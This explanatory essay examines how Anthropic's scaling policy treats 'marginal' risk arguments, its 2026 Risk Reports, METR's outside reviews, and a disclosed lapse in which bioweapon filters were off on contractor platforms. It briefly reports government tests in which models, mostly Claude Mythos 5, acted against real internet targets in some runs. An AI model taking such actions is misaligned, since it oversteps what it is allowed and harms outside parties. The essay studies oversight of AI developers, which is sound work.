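Equal allowances seem the most practical starting point for a handful of developers, because they require the least information from a regulator. A Shapley charge gives better incentives but requires estimates that nobody can make yet. Neither rule determines how much total risk the public should accept. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that companies should not decide this alone and that the question needs public debate.

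### Anthropic's rules for marginal arguments

No government has divided a limit on total AI risk among developers. The closest equivalent in a company's policy is a set of procedures for deciding whether to proceed when total risk is already high. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Extra duties apply to a report if Anthropic has determined that the risk imposed across the industry by "AI systems such as ours" is high and if it is justifying its decision to proceed partly by a marginal argument.

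It then has to publish an analysis of four matters:

- how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, now and in the near future
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If a marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

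These rules make a marginal argument harder to use and easier to criticise. They don't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop, and they don't limit how many times it can make the argument. A marginal argument also doesn't automatically trigger an external review. The policy requires one only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers models that meet Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits important information.

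Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first under the new policy, rated the risks from sabotage by AI, automated research, and known types of biological and chemical weapons as very low. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. It justified continuing by saying that the risks were low and that staying at the frontier let the company do useful things. It did not invoke the rules or argue that rivals had already made the world dangerous.

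The February report gives both a marginal rating and an "absolute" one, which it unusually defines as the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a useful test of whether a company's conduct would be acceptable if everyone copied it, but it is not an estimate of the total risk, because other developers may not behave like Anthropic. If Anthropic's yearly risk were 0.2% and each of four independent rivals had a risk of 2%, the test would give 1.0%, while the actual total would be 7.9%. If Anthropic applied its extra duties according to this definition, it might never have to discuss the danger from its rivals, however large it became.

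The same report also qualifies its low ratings because Anthropic may help other developers build similar models without similar safeguards, both by showing that powerful models are profitable and through leaks and imitation. The report calls this effect hard to quantify, but it belongs in any estimate of what a developer adds to the total risk, and it could be larger than the direct risk from the company's own models.

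According to ai.rud.is (2026), two ratings in the August *Risk Report* were worse than in February, but neither was above "low". Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment mainly because of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and an OpenAI model took two. Ratings this low would not meet the first condition for the extra duties, so the August report probably did not invoke the rules either.

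The duties depend on Anthropic's own ratings, so they would not apply if a rating were too optimistic. METR, an outside organization, has twice checked one of these ratings, the one for automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered in August was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

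The ratings also depend on whether the safeguards work as the company believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that the August report disclosed. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, so the added danger may have been small. But the filters were still off on those platforms in February, when Anthropic listed them among its main protections against biological and chemical weapons and rated the risk as very low.

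Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could ask for an outside review of a whole Risk Report but had not done so for the August report. Even a thorough review of one company would not measure the total risk from all developers. An assessor would need comparable figures from every developer, and a company has little reason to give a rival evidence that its own safeguards are weak. A regulator or another independent body could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the total.
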